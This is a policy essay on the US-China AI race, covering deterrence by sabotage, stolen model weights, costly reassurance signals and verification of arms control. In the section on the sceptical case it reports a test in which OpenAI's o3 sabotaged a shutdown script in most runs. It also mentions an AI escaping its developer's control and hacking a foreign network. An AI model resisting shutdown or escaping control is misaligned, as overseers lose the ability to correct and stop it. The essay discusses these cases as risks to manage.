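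Fearon's argument, if correct, weakens both the case for racing and much of the Manhattan Trap, because China would have less reason to attack a project that could not disarm it. But leaders might not agree with him. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that the danger of war depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. An American boast of coming dominance could therefore be dangerous even if false.

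### Would either side attack the other's data centres?

Rendall and colleagues doubt it for several reasons. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and many leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Hackers might not be able to stop a rival's programme. Missiles might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and bombing a nuclear power over its AI programme would be extremely risky.

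Yet states have taken such gambles. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles so close to its coast. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were plainly designing better versions of itself rapidly.

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests that governments are more cautious with rivals that can retaliate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States let China test its first bomb in 1964. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be much riskier, because both countries already have large nuclear forces.

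China may not even want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans go first, spy on them and then put the technology to better use. An attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Waiting and copying fits China's habit of staying a few months behind and its emphasis on using AI widely, but not the premise that Chinese leaders regard second place as fatal.

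Quiet sabotage seems much more likely than an open attack. Spies could damage equipment, corrupt software or threaten researchers, and their government could deny involvement. The country in the lead might also be the attacker. Mueller points out that a state with AGI might strike to stop others from getting it.

War could also start less directly. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could misjudge the balance of power and think it would win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. An AI race would also increase tension over Taiwan and its chip factories. Fearon sees one effect that could make war less likely, because commanders who suspect that hackers are inside their networks may hesitate to start a complicated operation.

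Because of these uncertainties, experts disagree about whether faster AI development is safer. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the main danger is a long period in which countries guess about their rivals' AI, so faster and more open progress could make war less likely. Miles Brundage replies in another chapter that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but if both governments regarded the race as a matter of survival, they would probably keep it secret.

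### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that rivals would interfere with a bid for superintelligence, but they think the threat of interference could create stability. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Two of them are unlikely opponents of a race, since Eric Schmidt's group wants a new offset strategy and Alexandr Wang has warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI.

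In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how deterrence would work. Countries would warn each other which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, above all fully automated AI research. A government that went ahead would face increasingly severe sabotage, with missile strikes as the last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable today because the best models need huge data centres that are hard to hide, most companies have poor security, and other countries could interrupt the supply of chips.

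One criticism of the plan, from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, is that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival wrecks it, so it may as well keep going if sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still make the country avoid the riskiest methods and divert money from research to protection. That seems right, though it means the threat would slow a determined rival but might not stop it.

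David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that if automated research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival might have no time to act after the research crossed the agreed line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts the process takes months to years. A government that took the shorter estimate seriously would have to strike earlier, on weaker evidence, and would be more likely to make a mistake.

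The threat could also become more dangerous with time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that companies may learn to protect their projects against hackers and spies, leaving missiles as the only way to enforce the threat. Later, better methods might let developers train powerful models without giant data centres, leaving no obvious target.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that countries avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But a company needs much the same protection to keep out thieves and other criminals. If a laboratory's security is weak enough for a foreign government to sabotage it, that government can probably also steal from it.

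Hendrycks and Khoja respond to many of these objections by saying that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous, with or without their plan. Agreed warnings seem better than surprise attacks, but the plan still relies on governments to judge correctly how close a secret project is to success and to choose a response that does not start a war.

### What stolen weights would be worth

A country that can't stop its rival might steal the rival's model instead. Katzke and Futerman think this leaves the United States with a dilemma. Weak security would let China keep pace using models the United States paid to develop, while strong security would give China more reason to attack. Very tight security might also discourage good researchers from joining, and would probably concentrate the work in a few places that a single strike could destroy.

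Stealing an American model would let China catch up, but it might not stay level for long. American companies have about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, so they could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. If those copies were doing AI research, the Americans would soon pull ahead again. China would have to keep stealing models, and the Americans might catch its spies at some point.

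A single stolen model might be enough to cancel the leader's advantage. If China stole a system that could find every weakness in its command networks, it could use that system to repair them, perhaps with far fewer chips than the attacker needed. The leader would still have the better AI, but no decisive weapon. Theft therefore weakens the idea that winning the race brings a permanent advantage more than it weakens the ordinary American lead.

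### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. As Rendall and colleagues report, he wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could "'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary, to get safety right". In his view, it could stop for a few months at the most dangerous moment and still finish first, then use its strength to get other countries to accept safety rules.

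This is a serious argument. If two countries are level, neither can pause without falling behind, but a country with a six-month lead can pause for three months and still be three months ahead. If automated research runs ten times as fast, as in the earlier example, AI systems might do the equivalent of two and a half years of ordinary safety research during that pause.

But the leading country would have to know how large its lead was, and published estimates cover only models that anyone can test. If both countries kept their best work secret, a cautious leader might not dare to pause at all. China would also have to refrain from stealing the model or attacking the project during the pause, when an attack would look most worthwhile.

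Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government that had raced so hard would choose to stop. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended. That is a little harsh, because the administration's June 2026 memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, but this rule for military systems doesn't commit the government to giving up part of a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have warned that officials in a race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

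Aschenbrenner is right that a large lead would be useful to a cautious government. But the measures needed to get that lead, such as a crash programme and talk of dominance, make the government less likely to be cautious and its rivals more likely to be alarmed.

### If the prize is large but not decisive

AI may instead improve quickly without a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman expect that other countries would then see a leader pulling ahead and have time to respond, and that much of the benefit would spread to them. The argument of The Manhattan Trap would be much weaker in this case. China would have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would have less reason to start a crash programme.

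The United States has held a large but temporary advantage before, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It gained great influence but did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Fearon gives North Korea as a present-day example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Even a huge increase in American wealth from AI would not let the United States safely invade a nuclear-armed country.

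Even a smaller prize would be worth having. Fearon thinks that if China were the first to get much better targeting from AI, it might be able to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States therefore has good reason to want a lead, or at least to prevent a Chinese one. But restraint is easier when the loser keeps more, as in the last row of the table above. Abraham and colleagues add that if followers benefit enough from the leader's work, coming second could even be better than leading.

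A lead over China would be little help against some of the other dangers. Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If an American company reached a new ability six months early, that would not prevent such people from using it once it spread.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI whether or not it builds AGI first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI weapons. This plan suits a government that does not know how much it would gain by being first, because most of the preparations would be useful whether the gain is large or small. They would not be enough if a rival could disarm the United States overnight, but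 on Fearon's evidence that is the least likely of the outcomes people fear.

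## Whether mutual restraint could work

The United States can prepare on its own for a rival's AI, but it can't avoid a race unless China also holds back. Each government would have to believe that the other was holding back, but neither has much reason to trust the other's word.

In the theory of the security dilemma, reassurance means taking a step that shows a rival one's peaceful aims. The step must be one that a security seeker can take at acceptable risk and that a revisionist state would prefer to avoid. Jervis and Glaser both thought states could sometimes ease the dilemma this way. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a mathematical model to show that reassurance is possible only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

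### What makes a signal believable

Suppose American officials think there is a 60 percent chance that China is a security seeker and would hold back if the United States did. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race, that chance would have to be above two thirds for them to hold back. The table shows how three Chinese actions would change their estimate, using invented values in the two middle columns.

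| Chinese action | Chance that a security seeker would do it | Chance that a revisionist would do it | American estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly speech | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| A cheap promise | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| A costly step | 90% | 30% | 82% |

The speech changes nothing because both kinds of state would give it. The costly step makes restraint the better choice. But if American officials expected that step and China didn't take it, their estimate would drop to about 18 percent, even if the real cause was a slow bureaucracy.

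To be convincing, a step has to hurt a revisionist more than a security seeker, usually because it gives up something needed only for attack. A large sacrifice is not enough on its own. In the earlier example, a race was worth 2 to each state. If China's step persuades the United States to hold back, China gets 4 from mutual restraint if it is a security seeker, or 5 from racing alone if it is a revisionist. The revisionist gains 3 and the security seeker only 2, so a revisionist would accept any sacrifice that a security seeker would.

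Mikhail Gorbachev, whose policies Kydd discusses, took such a step in December 1988. He told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault units trained to cross rivers. The Soviet army would badly need those units to invade West Germany but could defend East Germany without them.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd predicted, though the players risked far less than governments do. In the example, a government that holds back first and turns out to face a revisionist gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by racing. Smaller steps reduce that risk but are easier for a revisionist to imitate.

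Existing suspicion makes reassurance harder still. Karl Mueller writes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that foreign governments can nearly always find words or actions that fit what they already believe. When words and actions conflict, he expects governments to go by the actions. He also warns that although racing hard makes a country look threatening, restraint may not improve its image much.

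### What each step would cost

Few AI capabilities are as clearly offensive as a military river-crossing unit. The table compares five steps the United States could take, preferably with China doing the same.

| Step | Cost to the United States | Could China check it? | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches and major attacks** | Very little | No | None |
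| **Warning China about AI accidents** | Embarrassment, and clues about weaknesses | It could check a warning, but not a silence | Almost none |
| **Sharing safety research** | Some methods also make models more useful | Yes, by trying the methods | Small |
| **Finding and fixing flaws in shared software** | Fewer flaws for American spies to use | It could count the fixes, but not the flaws held back | Small for models, larger for spying |
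| **Limiting computing power** | Very high | Partly | Depends on the kind of limit |

### Promises about military use

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That July, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. But in November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

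In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, so the statement committed the United States to nothing new and gave China little evidence of its intentions. The promise may hold anyway, because neither leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. But outsiders could not check whether it was being kept, since an officer might approve whatever the software recommends, and a software update could remove the officer altogether.

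Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, if Scott Bessent's account is right. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same answer he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An air-defence battery that shoots down missiles automatically would break the first promise but probably not the second.

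No written statement released after the talks included the agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's own account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is very vague. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

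The American rule against supplying chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If Mueller is right that actions reveal more than words, Beijing will have learned more from the chip rule than from the talks.

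Even written statements can hide a disagreement. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they wanted strategic stability. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by the phrase.

### Warnings about accidents

An AI system that escaped its developer's control and broke into a foreign network could look like a government attack. To reduce that danger, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls.

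Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text used "AI incidents". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

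As late as November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the two countries need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

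A warning does not prove that an incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A government could make its later warnings more believable by reporting accidents that the other side would never have discovered, since it would be admitting failures for no immediate gain.

### Safety research and shared defences

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. As a first step, they want Chinese experts to join existing international forums on the subject.

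They also recommend that each country share the safety methods it has developed on its own. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

If the United States offered to share a safety method, China could test it without inspecting any American laboratory. But China would learn less about American intentions from the offer than Rendall and colleagues suggest, since a country bent on domination would also want its rival's AI under control. Sharing the method also carries some risk to the American lead, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it a better product and a better weapon.

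Defensive measures can reassure a rival too. Mueller points out that a country can protect its AI industry, or improve its ability to trace cyberattacks, without threatening anyone. Defending software can look more threatening, because the tools that find flaws for repair can also find them for attack. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Claude and GPT could make it easier to find and "weaponize" such flaws, ABC News reported.

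The United States could ease that fear by reporting flaws to the makers of software that both countries use. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the leading country found 50, and its rival was exposed to 45 of them. If the leader reported 40 of its 50, the rival would be exposed to about nine, the same number as before the leader pulled ahead.

Disclosing software flaws is probably the closest equivalent in AI to withdrawing a river-crossing unit, because a country planning a large cyberattack would lose far more by doing it than a country mainly worried about its own networks. But the United States would lose some of its ability to spy on China, and China could never be sure how many flaws the NSA had kept for itself.

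### Limits on computing power

Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms. A data centre with 50,000 H100s, about the size needed to train a frontier model, uses roughly 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it. But they can't tell from how much electricity it uses whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

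Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look alike and are found throughout the economy, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. That would expose commercial and military secrets. States accepted inspections of nuclear power stations partly because those inspections reveal little about a country's armed forces.

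A limit on total computing power would need less intrusive inspections than a ban on particular models. But it might not last, because Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to make giant data centres unnecessary.

What happens to the American lead depends on the form of the limit. The table uses the earlier leader-and-follower model, with the speeds that gave a six-month lead.

| Agreement | What happens to the six-month lead |
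|---|---|
| Both countries cut their own speed by half | It stays at six months |
| Both promise to cut it by half, but only the leader does | It falls to two months |
| Both may advance only up to the leader's present level | It disappears in about nine months |

The United States would prefer equal cuts, which would leave China permanently behind. China would prefer a common ceiling, which would take away the lead that Washington thinks it needs.

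### The sceptical case

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China supports international rules on AI because they would give it an advantage. They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China would gain if everyone slowed down, because it is behind in models and chips.

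They see China's diplomacy in this light. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets.

The argument about cheating is strong when an agreement relies on promises that nobody can check, but much weaker against steps that would help the United States even if China cheated, such as repairing American software or helping China avoid losing control of an AI system. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. If models like that are a danger, Americans have some interest in how well Chinese companies control theirs.

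Their point about the follower holds for a common ceiling but not for every limit. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on missile launchers left out multiple warheads, in which the United States was ahead. A leading country can sometimes write the rules in its own favour, though it still has to persuade its rival to sign.

The hardest objection to answer is that compliance would be difficult to verify. The article points out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. The article discloses that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this passage. Vaynman and Volpe reach much the same conclusion about inspections, but they still propose a way to achieve restraint. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry watermarks, use distinct hardware or follow special safety procedures.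 Companies would join to gain access to government contracts and profitable markets.

Such marks would make honest countries' forces easier to understand, but they would do little to catch a cheat, who could leave the mark off. The cartel would still need a way to find unmarked military systems, which was the original problem.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, software and access to foreign data centres, and develop American AI as fast as possible. They doubt that inspectors could monitor computing power, but their plan requires officials to track chips around the world. The record so far is discouraging, both for verifying an agreement and for enforcing export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and chipmaking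 will last five to ten years. That could be a reason to negotiate soon, while the United States still has something China wants.

### Two treaties

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which they promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, for example by collecting radioactive dust, so none had to let in inspectors. The treaty allowed underground tests, which were harder to identify.

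The treaty reduced fallout but did not end the competition. None of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere again. However, they kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. China, which had not signed, tested its first bomb the next year.

The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty banned the weapons but had no provision for inspections, and the same equipment can make vaccines or anthrax. Soviet leaders hid much of their programme in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

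Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were still running a secret one. American restraint failed to reassure the Soviets because they couldn't verify it. But the United States lost little by keeping its word, since it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

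A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is more like the second treaty, because it concerns what people do inside buildings that look the same whether or not the promise is kept. A limit on very large data centres would be somewhat more like the first. Detecting violations would still not be enough by itself. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it.

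### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

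The United States and China both belong to the G20 and have already endorsed human control in some form, so a general statement should be fairly easy to get. The independent checks are the most ambitious part, and their value would depend on what the checkers could see. If the checkers had to rely on documents that each government chose to give them, Chinese and American officials would have little more reason to trust each other than before.
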